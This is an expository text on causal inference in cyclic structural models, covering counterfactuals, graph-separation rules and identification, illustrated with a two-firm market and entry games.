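A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Such questions matter for policy because the evidence usually comes from how people behaved before the policy existed. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) uses the example of a government that imposes price controls on a good for the first time. The market set the price until then, so the past data come from a system in which price responded to demand.

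To answer a question about what would have happened, the modeller infers the noise from what did happen, replaces the equation that would have been different, and solves the model again with the same noise. Suppose A made 10 and B made 8, and we want to know what B would have made if it had known that A was held to 8. If each firm foresaw the other's actual output, B's equation gives 8 = 12 − ½ × 10 + noise, so B's noise was 1. With A held to 8 and the same noise, B would have made 12 − ½ × 8 + 1 = 9.

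But if the firms did not foresee the noise, B expected A to make 8. B's equation is then 8 = 12 − ½ × 8 + noise, so its noise was 0, and it would still have made 8 with A held to 8. The same record gives different answers under the two assumptions about what the firms foresaw, so the modeller must decide what they knew in the actual case as well as in the imagined one.

Bongers and colleagues define counterfactuals with a *twin* model, which contains two copies of every variable and one set of noise terms that both copies share. One copy describes what happened, and the modeller intervenes on the other. The twin of a simple SCM is also simple, so every counterfactual about fixing variables in such a model has a unique answer.

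Experiments may still be unable to reveal the answer to a counterfactual question. Bongers and colleagues give two models in which x₁ and e₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the first model, x₂ = x₁ × e₂, and in the second, x₂ = e₂. Whatever value an experimenter gives x₁, x₂ is 1 half the time in both models, so no experiment can distinguish them. But suppose x₁ and x₂ were both 1. Had x₁ been −1, x₂ would have been −1 in the first model and 1 in the second. Neither model has a cycle, so this limit is not specific to cyclic models.

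The same problem arises when agents randomise. A modeller can know that a trader goes to market half the time without knowing whether the trader would have gone on a particular day if her situation had been different. Hammond and colleagues deal with this by assuming that what she chose in one situation, or under one decision rule, is no evidence about what she would have chosen in another.

Multiple equilibria also make it unclear whether the equilibrium that occurred is a guide to the one that would have occurred under an intervention. Suppose two traders both went to market, and a stallholder who had forecast this brought his goods. Now suppose the stallholder had instead announced beforehand that he would stay at home, and that the traders don't care whether he comes. Under what Hammond and colleagues call the *simplicity principle*, the modeller solves the whole game again, so the traders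 might also have stayed at home. Under the *closest possible world principle*, the modeller keeps every rule that the intervention couldn't affect, so the traders still go. The second answer is more sensible here, but computing it means tracing the change through cycles and choices that may have several solutions. Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in their main text and give an algorithm for the other in an appendix.

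Many policies adjust a variable without fixing it, for example by lowering every class size by five pupils. In *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) study changes that multiply a variable's equation by a scale factor and then add a constant. A scale factor of 0 gives the ordinary do-operator, and the machine corresponds to a scale factor of 1 and a constant of 3. They prove that if the original equations form a contraction and no scale factor is above 1 in absolute value, the changed twin model is simple, so its counterfactuals are well defined.

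The limit on scale factors excludes one of the paper's motivating questions, what would happen if everyone received 20% more of a drug, because the factor is then 1.2. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, since the proof would also work for any factor below 1/L, where L is the contraction constant. For the two firms L is ½, so the proof would cover factors below 2. Raising A's response by 20% gives a = 14.4 − 0.6b, and the firms make about 10.3 and 6.9. The equations have a solution until the factor reaches 4. Then a = 48 − 2b and b = 12 − ½a, and substituting the second into the first gives a = 24 + a, which has no solution.

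### When the arrows mislead

In an acyclic model, intervening on one variable can affect another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. This can fail in a cyclic model, as in the earlier example where setting x₁ changed x₄ although no path connected them.

Neal (2011) found in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* that d-separation can fail to imply conditional independence even when the whole model has exactly one solution for every value of the noise. His counterexample has seven variables, each 0 or 1. X₄ and X₅ are independent coin flips. X₂ and X₃ depend on each other and on a third coin flip, X₁, in a way that leaves both values of X₂ possible. X₇ copies X₆. X₆ takes the opposite value to X₇ if X₂ + X₄ + X₅ is odd, and is 0 if the sum is even.

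The sum must be even, because if it were odd, X₆ and X₇ would have to be both equal and different. So if an experimenter sets X₅ to 0, X₂ always equals the value the experimenter gives X₄. This happens even though the arrows run from X₂, X₄ and X₅ into X₆, and no chain of arrows leads from X₄ to X₂. As in the earlier example, the effect arises only because the equations would otherwise have no solution.

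Neal reports that Judea Pearl suggested a remedy to him, requiring that the variables can reach the solution by a causal process. Starting from any values, the modeller repeatedly recomputes each variable from the variables with arrows into it, and some order of updating must always end at the solution. Influence then travels only along arrows. The two firms pass this test, but Neal's example fails it because X₆ and X₇ flip forever from some starting values. Neal adds that having to verify such a condition makes cyclic graphs less attractive.

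Bongers and colleagues instead rely on unique solvability for subsets of the variables. In a simple SCM, a variable can affect only those it can reach along arrows. If one variable still affects another while an experimenter holds all the others fixed, there must be a direct arrow from the first to the second. Neal's model isn't simple, because the equations for X₂ and X₃ have two solutions on their own. The steeper market is simple, so its arrows are reliable in this sense even though it fails Pearl's test.

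The converse of the guarantee is false. In the model x₂ = x₁ × e₂, an arrow leads from x₁ to x₂, but setting x₁ never changes the distribution of x₂. The guarantee also doesn't cover two agents who each make a yes-or-no choice and respond to the other's, because such a model is never simple. For those agents, the modeller has to solve the equations under each intervention to find out what it affects.

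## Reading independence from a graph with cycles

D-separation is the standard rule for working out from an acyclic graph, without knowing the equations, which variables must be independent. Modellers use it to test a graph against data and to choose which variables to hold fixed when estimating a causal effect, and algorithms that learn graphs from data rely on it. But the rule can fail when the graph has a cycle, even in a simple SCM.

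### Chains and colliders

Take the market in which A announces its output before B chooses, and add A's contract and B's energy cost:

contract → a → b ← energy cost

The contract affects b only through a, so someone who already knows a learns nothing more about b from the contract. The path from the contract to b is a chain, and conditioning on a, which means looking only at cases where a has a particular value, blocks that path.

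Two arrows meet at b, which makes b a collider on the path from a to the energy cost. A's output and B's energy cost are independent across all weeks, but they are related among the weeks when B made little. If energy was cheap in such a week, A's output was probably high. Conditioning on a collider therefore opens a blocked path. Conditioning on something the collider affects, such as B's wage bill, has the same effect.

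A path is blocked if it contains a non-collider that the modeller conditions on. It is also blocked if it contains a collider and the modeller conditions on neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. Two variables are d-separated given a set of others if conditioning on that set blocks every path between them. In an acyclic SCM with independent noise terms, variables that are d-separated given a set are always independent given that set.

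### Where d-separation fails

The standard counterexample comes from Spirtes (2013), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, a paper first published in 1995. Its graph has four variables:

V₀ → V₂, V₁ → V₃, V₂ ⇄ V₃

The two paths between V₀ and V₁ are V₀ → V₂ → V₃ ← V₁ and V₀ → V₂ ← V₃ ← V₁. V₂ is a non-collider on the first path and V₃ is a non-collider on the second, so conditioning on both variables blocks both paths. V₀ and V₁ are therefore d-separated given V₂ and V₃.

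Spirtes proves that d-separation works for linear equations with independent noise, even in a cyclic graph. For example, suppose V₂ = V₀ − ½V₃ + U₂ and V₃ = V₁ − ½V₂ + U₃. Knowing V₂ and V₃ is then the same as knowing V₀ + U₂ and V₁ + U₃. These sums share no variables, so V₀ and V₁ remain independent given V₂ and V₃.

Now let V₀ and V₁ determine how strongly each loop variable responds to the other:

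V₂ = V₀V₃ + U₂

V₃ = V₁V₂ + U₃

Here V₀, V₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent standard normal variables. Solving the equations gives

V₂ = (U₂ + V₀U₃) / (1 − V₀V₁)

V₃ = (U₃ + V₁U₂) / (1 − V₀V₁)

The closer V₀V₁ is to 1, the more the loop amplifies the noise. If V₀ and V₁ are both 0.9, the denominator 1 − V₀V₁ is 0.19, but if V₁ is −0.9 it is 1.81. Seeing V₂ and V₃ both close to zero is therefore evidence that the loop isn't amplifying much. Someone who sees this and then learns that V₀ is 0.9 should think V₁ much less likely to be near 0.9 than near −0.9. So V₀ and V₁ are dependent given V₂ and V₃, although V₂ and V₃ d-separate them.

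The joint probability density also shows that V₀ and V₁ are dependent given V₂ and V₃. It is the product of the four normal densities, with U₂ and U₃ written in terms of the other variables, and |1 − V₀V₁|. Spirtes prints the reciprocal of this last factor, but the conclusion is the same. Once V₂ and V₃ are fixed, each normal density depends on V₀ or V₁ but not both, while |1 − V₀V₁| depends on both and can't be written as a function of V₀ times a function of V₁.

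The failure persists even when V₀V₁ can't equal 1, the value at which the equations have no solution. If V₀ and V₁ are instead uniform on (−1, 1), the loop has exactly one solution for every possible value, and the model is simple, but the correlation between V₀ and V₁ given V₂ = V₃ = 0 is −1/3.

The extra factor is the determinant from the solvability test, det(I − B), with B now holding the slopes of the equations at the solution. It is always 1 in an acyclic model and constant in a linear one, so it cannot link two variables in either case. In a loop with curved responses, the slopes depend on the variables, and the determinant generally links them. Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, give an example with four variables in a ring, each equal to tanh(0.9 × the previous variable + 0.5) plus noise. Opposite variables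 are d-separated given the other two, but they are still dependent given those two. No variable multiplies another in these equations, so curvature alone is enough to create the dependence.

Discrete variables have probabilities instead of densities, so this factor doesn't arise. In *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, first published with Dechter in 1996, Pearl (2013) claimed that d-separation therefore works for discrete feedback systems. The proof assumed only that the whole model has exactly one solution. Neal's seven-variable counterexample meets that assumption, but X₄ and X₅, which are d-separated given X₂, always match when X₂ is 0. Bongers and colleagues repair the claim by requiring that the equations for any set of variables, together with all their direct and indirect causes, have exactly one solution. Neal's model doesn't meet this condition.

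### σ-separation

Forré and Mooij introduced σ-separation (sigma-separation) in 2017 to cover nonlinear cycles. It differs from d-separation only in when a non-collider blocks a path:

1. Group the variables into strongly connected components. In the four-variable graph these are {V₀}, {V₁} and {V₂, V₃}.
2. List the paths between the two variables of interest.
3. Treat colliders as before. A collider blocks a path unless the modeller conditions on it or on something downstream of it.
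4. Let a non-collider in the conditioning set block a path only if the path has an arrow from it to a variable in a different component.
5. If every path is blocked, the two variables are σ-separated.

On the path V₀ → V₂ → V₃ ← V₁, the arrow out of V₂ leads to a node in the same component, V₃. Conditioning on V₂ therefore no longer blocks the path, and conditioning on the collider V₃ opens it. So V₀ and V₁ are not σ-separated given V₂ and V₃, which allows for the dependence in Spirtes's example. They are still σ-separated when the modeller conditions on nothing, because the collider V₃ blocks this path and the collider V₂ blocks the other.

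Conditioning on a loop variable can still block a path that leaves the loop. If V₃ also affects a fifth variable, V₄, then V₀ and V₄ are σ-separated given V₃, because every path between them leaves the loop through the arrow V₃ → V₄.

Spirtes's own solution, which Forré and Mooij generalised, makes the reason for the new rule easier to see. He replaces the graph with an acyclic *collapsed graph*. Each outside cause of a loop gets an arrow to every variable in the loop, and the loop variables are joined by arrows in an arbitrary order. In the example, V₀ and V₁ both get arrows to V₂ and V₃, so V₂ becomes an ordinary collider between V₀ and V₁. This matches the solved equations, where V₂ and V₃ each depend on both V₀ and V₁. Ordinary d-separation in the collapsed graph gives valid independences.

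Bongers and colleagues state the condition under which σ-separation is sound, meaning that σ-separated variables are independent. The model must have exactly one solution and be uniquely solvable with respect to each strongly connected component. Every simple SCM meets this condition. They use the equations x₁ = x₁ and x₂ = x₂ to show why having at least one solution isn't enough. No arrow joins the two variables, but the equations allow a solution in which they vary together and are always equal. Similarly, two pairs of traders in towns that have no contact could make correlated choices if both pairs use the same weather forecast to decide whether to go to market. A graph that leaves out the selection rule also leaves out this common cause.

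Dadgostari and Nazemi apply σ-separation to the equilibrium of a game. They require any noise that enters more than one player's equation to appear in the graph as a common cause. A shock to fuel prices that raises the two firms' costs would need its own node.

### What σ-separation misses

σ-separation is sound but incomplete, because it can miss independences that hold for a particular kind of model. In the linear version of the four-variable example, V₀ and V₁ are independent given V₂ and V₃, but they aren't σ-separated. Claassen and Mooij (2023), in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs*, therefore call σ-separation too weak for linear or discrete models. They add that the problem also arises in practice with nonlinear systems, because modellers often approximate them with linear equations.

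The missed independence can be evidence of a cycle. According to Spirtes, the linear model implies only two basic independences: V₀ and V₁ are independent when nothing else is known, and given both V₂ and V₃. No acyclic graph implies exactly the same independences for linear models, even with extra variables. But these independences don't determine which outside variable affects which loop variable because, as Thomas Richardson pointed out to Spirtes, the graph with V₀ → V₃ and V₁ → V₂ implies the same two.

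### Models with finitely many values

Neither d-separation nor σ-separation is guaranteed to work for two agents who each make a yes-or-no choice and respond to each other, because such a model never has exactly one solution. In *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025) propose a third rule, p-separation, that covers these models. The p stands for post-selection, which means keeping only the cases that pass a test.

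To apply the rule, the modeller cuts each loop by copying one of its variables. The copy starts at a random value, and the original's outgoing arrows now start from the copy instead. The modeller then adds a node that records whether the copy and the original agree, and conditions on agreement. Two variables are p-separated if they are d-separated in at least one of the acyclic graphs that can be made this way.

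In the four-variable graph, p-separation gives the opposite results to σ-separation. V₀ and V₁ are p-separated given V₂ and V₃, but not without conditioning. To see how V₀ and V₁ can be dependent, suppose two agents each toss a coin to decide whether to copy the other or do the opposite. V₀ and V₁ are the tosses, and V₂ and V₃ are the choices. The equations have solutions only if both agents copy or both do the opposite. Ferradini and colleagues keep only those cases, so the two tosses always agree.

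| | d-separation | σ-separation | p-separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ and V₁ are independent when nothing else is known | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| V₀ and V₁ are independent given V₂ and V₃ | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Cyclic models in which the rule is sound | Linear models with continuous noise in every equation; discrete models that meet the condition on causes | Models with exactly one solution, overall and for each strongly connected component | Models with finitely many values and a solution for at least some of the noise |

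Ferradini and colleagues prove that p-separation is sound and complete for the models it covers. Complete means that if two variables aren't p-separated, they are dependent in some model with that graph. The companion paper, *Cyclic quantum causal modelling with a graph separation theorem* (2025), explains that no sound rule could therefore find more independences from the graph alone. The theorem doesn't cover continuous variables such as the firms' outputs, because a continuous copy would match its original with probability zero.

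The theorem also depends on how Ferradini and colleagues assign probabilities, which is to give every solution the same weight for a given value of the noise. If the two traders' only solutions are that both go to market or both stay at home, each has probability ½. Real traders may not follow this selection rule. The treatment of cases without a solution is harder to accept when the model describes agents. Two fair coins tossed separately disagree half the time, and the agents would still do something then, even if the equations don't describe it.

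### Two firms with incentives

Suppose a government gives each firm a subsidy that raises the constant in its equation, by x for A and by y for B:

a = 12 + x − ½b + e_A

b = 12 + y − ½a + e_B

The graph is the same as before, with the subsidies in place of V₀ and V₁ and the outputs in place of V₂ and V₃. Suppose the noise terms are independent with equal variance, and both firms foresee them. For fixed subsidies, the solution is

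a = constant + (4/3)e_A − (2/3)e_B

b = constant − (2/3)e_A + (4/3)e_B

If each noise term has variance 1, each output has variance 16/9 + 4/9 = 20/9, and the covariance between the two outputs is −8/9 − 8/9 = −16/9. The correlation between a and b given both subsidies is therefore −16/20 = −0.8. Deleting the loop to make the graph acyclic leaves only x → a and y → b, which implies a correlation of zero.

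Deleting the loop would give the right correlation if neither firm foresaw the noise, because each firm's noise would then affect only its own output. But a correlation of zero doesn't prove there is no loop. If the firms respond with slopes s and t, the correlation is (s + t)/√((1 + s²)(1 + t²)), which is zero whenever t = −s. For example, A might raise its output by half of any increase in B's, while B cuts its output by half of any increase in A's.

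### Choosing what to adjust for

To estimate a causal effect from records instead of an experiment, a modeller usually picks an *adjustment set*, the variables to hold fixed so that only the causal effect remains. Suppose the modeller wants to know how a affects b, draws only the arrow a → b, and adjusts for both subsidies. This set is valid in that acyclic graph. But in data from the two firms, b falls by 0.8 for each extra unit of a, whereas an intervention on a that B knows about lowers b by only 0.5 per unit. The estimate differs because it also includes A's response to B, and more data would not correct this error.

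Adjusting for a variable in the loop can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the government assigns the subsidies at random, so that comparing cases with different values of x gives the correct total effect on b, which is −2/3 per unit. A modeller who also adjusts for a, to see whether x affects b directly, finds that b rises by 0.4 per unit of x, even though x has no direct effect on b. If A gets a larger subsidy but makes the same amount as before, B has probably had a favourable shock, which raised b and held a down. The variable a is a collider on the path x → a ← b, so conditioning on a opens that path.

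A modeller should choose the adjustment set with the loop still in the graph, and use σ-separation unless there is good reason to believe d-separation applies. Bongers and colleagues note that existing adjustment criteria for a broader class of cyclic models also apply to simple SCMs. The arrows in the collapsed graph show dependence in the solved equations, not direct causation, so it can't replace the original graph. For example, it has an arrow from A's subsidy to B's output, but if someone fixes A's output, the subsidy no longer affects B.

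## Estimating the model from data

Someone who has only records of the two firms' outputs must estimate how each firm responds to the other, and even unlimited records may not settle this. Take the earlier case in which both firms foresee independent noise of variance 1, so that each output has variance 20/9 and their covariance is −16/9, and let the noise be normal. Three models reproduce these figures exactly:

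| Model | A's response to b | B's response to a | Noise variances (A, B) | Change in b when someone raises a by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 1 | −0.5 |
| Only B responds | 0 | −0.8 | 20/9, 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Only A responds | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8, 20/9 | 0 |

The models are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they imply the same distribution for everything the modeller observes, but they imply different effects of interventions. A quantity is *identified* if one could compute it from unlimited data of a stated kind, given the model's assumptions. B's response to a is not identified here.

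The reason is a shortage of equations. Means, variances and covariances describe a normal distribution completely. The two means fix the constants in the firms' equations, which leaves two variances and one covariance to determine two slopes and two noise variances. If s is A's slope and t is B's, the records require only that

s + t = −0.8 × (1 + st)

For every t except −1.25, some s satisfies this. For instance, t = 1 and s = −1 satisfy it, so the records don't even show whether B expands or cuts back when A expands. If a hidden cause may also affect both firms' noise, there is a fifth unknown.

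The gap between the number of unknowns and the number of equations grows with the number of agents. When m variables all respond to each other, there are m² unknown slopes and noise variances but only m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances to estimate them from. Dadgostari and Nazemi give two stable models of three variables with the same covariances. Raising the first variable by 1 raises the second by 0.218 in one model and lowers it by 1.352 in the other. They prove that such pairs almost always exist for Gaussian loops with unrestricted slopes and no outside influences.

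Economic theory can supply a restriction, such as that the two firms have the same slope. The equation above then has only two solutions, −½ and −2, so the steeper market, with noise of variance 4, produces the same records as the original one. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that two agents with equal slopes always leave such a reciprocal pair if their outputs are correlated. We can select −½ by assuming that repeated full adjustment converges, but this gives the wrong model if the true market is the steeper one.

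### An incentive that moves one firm

Suppose the government again assigns A a random subsidy, which adds x to the constant in A's equation, and both firms know x. Each unit of x raises a by 4/3 and lowers b by 2/3. Dividing the change in b by the change in a gives −½, which is B's response to a. The subsidy is an *instrument*, a variable that is unrelated to the firms' noise and moves b only by moving a. Philip Wright used this idea in his 1928 appendix on supply and demand.

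The ratio is wrong if the subsidy also reaches B by another route. Suppose A's subsidised supplier also sells to B, so each unit of subsidy raises B's constant by 0.2. Then a rises by 1.2, b falls by 0.4, and the ratio is −1/3. The modeller can't detect this error from records of x, a and b alone. The ratio is also unreliable if the instrument barely changes a, because the modeller then divides by a number that is mostly sampling error.

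When agents forecast, the result also depends on who knows about the incentive. If A knows about the subsidy and B doesn't, a rises by 1 and b stays the same. The ratio of b's change to a's change is then 0, which is correct for secret changes to A's output but wrong for announced ones.

If the firms' noise terms are independent, one subsidy is enough to find both slopes. The modeller uses the subsidy to find t, and the variances and covariance then determine s. If the noise terms may share a hidden cause, the modeller needs a second incentive that moves only B.

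For larger graphs, Foygel, Draisma and Drton (2011), in *Half-trek criterion for generic identifiability of linear structural equation models*, turned this kind of reasoning into a graphical test. A half-trek is a path that follows arrows forwards, except that its first step may go through a hidden common cause. A path of length zero counts. The test works through the equations one at a time:

1. Take a variable v with k direct causes.
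2. Choose k helper variables. None may be v itself or share a hidden cause with v.
3. Link the helpers to the k direct causes by half-treks that, roughly speaking, do not overlap.
4. If a half-trek leads from v to one of the helpers, solve that helper's equation first.

Without a subsidy, the only possible helper for B's equation is a. Since b affects a, the modeller must estimate A's equation first, but by the same argument, estimating A's equation requires estimating B's first. With the subsidy x, the modeller can estimate B's equation using x as the helper, and then estimate A's using x and b as helpers.

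If every equation passes, the slopes are identified for almost all values of the coefficients. A computer can run the test quickly even on large graphs, and the test covers cyclic graphs, which little earlier work had addressed. However, the slopes can also be identified in some graphs that fail the test.

A modeller who only wants the effect of a variable outside the loop may not need to estimate the slopes inside it. In an example from Dadgostari and Nazemi, a treatment raises an outcome by 1 directly, and a loop between the outcome and another variable amplifies this to 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. Comparing cases with more and less treatment without adjustment gives 2.14, because of a confounder outside the loop. Adjusting for the confounder gives the correct 1.43.

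### Experiments on chosen variables

An experimenter who can set A's output at random can measure B's response directly, and vice versa. With more agents, direct responses are harder to separate from indirect ones. *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows which experiments are enough to identify the direct responses when the equations are linear and there may be hidden common causes.

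Take the market with three firms, and suppose the experimenter sets only A's output. Each extra unit then lowers b by 1/3 and c by 1/3. The change in b combines B's direct response to A with its response to the change in C:

−1/3 = (B's response to a) − 1/3 × (B's response to c)

An experiment that sets only C's output gives

−1/3 = (B's response to c) − 1/3 × (B's response to a)

The only solution is that both responses are −½. The experimenter has found B's direct response to A without ever holding C fixed.

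The general requirement, called the *pair condition*, is that for every ordered pair of variables, some experiment sets the first at random and measures the second while leaving it free. Hyttinen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for finding all the slopes from covariances. If one pair is missing, they can construct a second model with different slopes that matches the data from every experiment that was run. To find how the noise terms vary together, each pair of variables must also be free together in at least one experiment.

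For four variables, experiments that set {1, 2}, {2, 4}, {1, 4} and {3} are enough. Larger systems also need few experiments if each one sets many variables. According to *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012), K well-chosen experiments can satisfy the pair condition for as many variables as there are ways to choose half of the K experiments, rounding down. Five experiments can therefore cover ten variables. Each variable is set in a different two of the five experiments, so for any two variables, some experiment sets the first and leaves the second free.

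Hyttinen and colleagues require the equations to have a unique solution under every experiment. For linear models, this is the same condition on principal minors that makes an SCM simple. They also assume that randomising a variable removes every influence on it and leaves the other equations unchanged. Forecasting agents may violate the second part of this assumption. If A's rivals learn that A's output is now random, they no longer know what it will be, and each responds to its average instead of the value drawn. To measure their response to a known output, the experimenter must announce each draw before they choose.

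### Changes in the noise

Sometimes nobody can set an output, but the firms' operating conditions differ between periods or regions. Suppose A's noise variance is 4 instead of 1 in some regions because its machines there are old, and nothing else differs. The variance of a is then higher by 16/3 in those regions, and its covariance with b is lower by 8/3. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance gives −½, which is B's response. A hidden cause that affects both firms does not alter this result if its effects are the same in every region.

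The backShift method, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2015, estimates linear cyclic models without requiring knowledge of which variables' noise changed between environments. It searches for slopes that let changes in the variances of separate noise terms explain all the differences between the covariance matrices. With two firms, comparing two environments gives only one equation for two slopes, so the method needs at least three environments.

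If we don't know which noise changed, more than one model can fit the data. When A's noise grows, a and b vary more along a line on which b falls by ½ for each unit that a rises. The same line would result if B's noise had grown and A cut its output by 2 for each unit that B added. Adding a third environment, in which B's noise grows, still leaves two possible models, one with both slopes equal to −½ and one with both equal to −2. The method rules out the second by assuming that the product of the slopes around any loop is less than 1 in absolute value.

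It also assumes that the responses are the same in every environment, which is doubtful when agents know which environment they are in. If B can't foresee what A's old machines will do, it doesn't respond to their breakdowns, so the comparison gives an estimated response of zero. If A's unreliability leads B to adopt a more cautious rule, the slope differs between regions, so no single set of slopes describes them all.

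### The shape of the noise

The three models in the opening table are indistinguishable only because the noise is normal. Suppose each firm's noise is uniform, with every value in some range equally likely. A plot of b against a then fills a parallelogram. One pair of sides has slope −½, because a shock to A moves b by −½ for each unit of a. The other pair has slope −2, because a shock to B moves a by −½ for each unit of b. If only B responded, two sides would be vertical, so the plot rules that model out. With normal noise, the points form an ellipse, so there are no side slopes to distinguish the models.

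*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea to any number of variables. Independent components analysis recovers separate noise sources from their mixtures. It works if at most one source is Gaussian and the sources are independent, which here means that no hidden cause affects two variables. The analysis recovers each row of I − B, but not the row's scale or which variable it belongs to. The program therefore tries every way of matching rows to variables that gives each variable a nonzero coefficient in its own equation.

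For an acyclic model, only one matching works. *Local Causal Discovery with Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2024) also notes that different cyclic models can produce the same distribution, even with non-Gaussian noise. In the parallelogram, nothing shows which sides belong to which firm, and swapping them changes both slopes from −½ to −2. When no loops share a variable, the alternative models reverse some of the loops, and the product of the slopes around each reversed loop becomes its reciprocal, which here changes it from ¼ to 4.

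If no loops share a variable, at most one candidate is stable. Lacerda and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 simulated points from a five-variable model containing a loop with product 0.6. The method returned two candidates, and the stable one was correct. When loops do share a variable, several candidates may be stable.

Choosing between models by their stability is risky, even if the real system is stable. Hyttinen and colleagues describe a stable system in which a rise of 1 in x₁ lowers x₂ by 0.7 directly and by another 0.64 through x₃, while a rise of 1 in x₂ raises x₁ by 0.9. If nobody measures x₃, the slope from x₁ to x₂ is −1.34 and the slope from x₂ to x₁ is 0.9. Their product is about −1.2, so this correct model counts as unstable. The reversed loop has a product of about −0.83 and counts as stable. A modeller who chose it would conclude that raising x₁ by 1 *raises* x₂ by 1.1.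 This mistake can happen without a hidden common cause, since x₃ lies between x₁ and x₂.

Hidden common causes enlarge the set of equivalent models further. *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026) characterises that set for linear models.

### Unknown targets and unknown sensors

The methods described so far mostly assume linear equations. SCOUT drops this assumption by fitting contractive functions with neural networks, and it also infers which variables an experiment affected. Turkoglu and colleagues tested it on simulated cyclic networks of ten variables that met the contraction assumption. They ran ten experiments with 1,000 samples each. Each experiment changed one variable, which the data given to SCOUT did not identify.

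The experiments used three kinds of change and three noise distributions. The table gives the scores for finding the changed variable, averaged over ten trials, where 1 is perfect.

| Change to the variable | SCOUT: Gaussian, exponential, Gumbel noise | backShift: same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the noise's average | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.87, 0.86 |
| Rescale the noise | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
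| Reverse the sign of its response to its causes | 0.26, 0.59, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.31, 0.42 |

SCOUT also recovered the graph almost perfectly, except when the response was reversed and the noise was Gaussian. With shifts and Gaussian noise, SCOUT's score for finding the changed variable stayed at 1.00 as the networks grew from 10 to 70 variables, while backShift's fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The comparison favours SCOUT because backShift assumes linear equations and the simulated ones were nonlinear.

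The last row of the table matters most for agents. A firm that adopts a new decision rule changes how it responds to others, not just the average of its noise. SCOUT was worst at locating this kind of change because, according to Turkoglu and colleagues, it alters the data less than the other kinds do.

On data from SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity, SCOUT scored 0.978 for finding the targets but recovered the graph imperfectly, which the paper attributes to mechanisms that need not be contractive. SCOUT was also tested on measurements of 61 genes in melanoma cells. The true graph for these genes is unknown, so the test could show only that SCOUT predicted held-out data better than the alternatives. The paper's theorem assumes no hidden common causes, and even with unlimited data it guarantees only a class of equivalent graphs.

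Estimation is even harder if nobody observes the firms' outputs. Suppose the only data are an index of fuel use and an index of freight traffic, each a weighted sum of the two firms' outputs with unknown weights. If H is the matrix of weights, the indices equal H(I − B)⁻¹u. The data depend on H and B only through the product H(I − B)⁻¹, so a modeller can choose different slopes and adjust the weights to fit the data equally well. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that, for two or more variables, such data provide no information about the slopes if the modeller knows neither the weights nor which arrows exist. Neither non-Gaussian noise nor shifts that leave the slopes unchanged remove this ambiguity.

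Experiments that cut a variable off from its usual causes can remove this ambiguity. With d variables, experiments on d − 1 of them are enough if the remaining variable directly affects all the others. Otherwise, every variable needs its own experiment. One experiment is therefore enough for the two firms. Three variables that form a ring, each directly affecting only the next, require three experiments, or only one if the modeller already knows that they form a ring.

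Dadgostari and Nazemi's counts leave out a good deal of measurement. The modeller must also know how the indices respond to pushes of known size on each variable, both before and during every experiment, and the weights must not change.

### When several equilibria fit the same market

Yes-or-no choices raise another problem, because even a fully specified model may not predict a single distribution. Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a local market. Firm i earns uᵢ if it enters alone, uᵢ − ½ if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. So if the other firm enters, firm i enters when uᵢ is above ½, and if the other stays out, it enters when uᵢ is above 0. The uᵢ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and both firms know both values.

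Each firm has probability ½ of staying out regardless of what the other does, ¼ of entering regardless, and ¼ of entering only if the other stays out. If both firms are of the last kind, which has probability 1/16, there are two equilibria, and in each one a different firm enters alone. Otherwise there is exactly one equilibrium.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither firm enters | 4/16 |
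| Both firms enter | 1/16 |
| Only firm 1 enters | Between 5/16 and 6/16 |
| Only firm 2 enters | Between 5/16 and 6/16 |

The model has no selection rule, so it gives only a range for the probability of each single-entrant outcome. But the probability that exactly one firm enters is 11/16 under any rule. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss used this fact in work published around 1990 to model the number of firms in a market instead of their identities. The approach loses information about which firms enter, and it works only if the firms are similar enough that the number of entrants doesn't depend on which equilibrium occurs. It also excludes randomised choices, because if both firms randomise in the contested markets, sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does.

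Elie Tamer showed in 2003 that the identities are still useful. He distinguished models that have no solution for some values of the noise from incomplete models, which have several solutions for some values, and used the bounds on each outcome's probability to learn about the payoffs. He also gave conditions under which the payoffs are identified without any selection rule. For example, a variable may affect only firm 2's profit and sometimes make firm 2's choice almost certain. In markets where it does, the modeller can treat that choice as known and estimate firm 1's payoffs as if firm 1 were deciding alone.

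Without such a variable, the data may give only a range of parameter values. Suppose 160 markets contain 40 with neither firm, 10 with both, 55 with only firm 1 and 55 with only firm 2. Let d₁ be firm 1's loss when firm 2 enters, and d₂ firm 2's loss when firm 1 enters. Ignoring sampling error, the 10 markets with both firms imply that (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = ¼. The bounds on the single-entrant outcomes then limit d₁ to between 0.375 and 0.6, and d₁ determines d₂.

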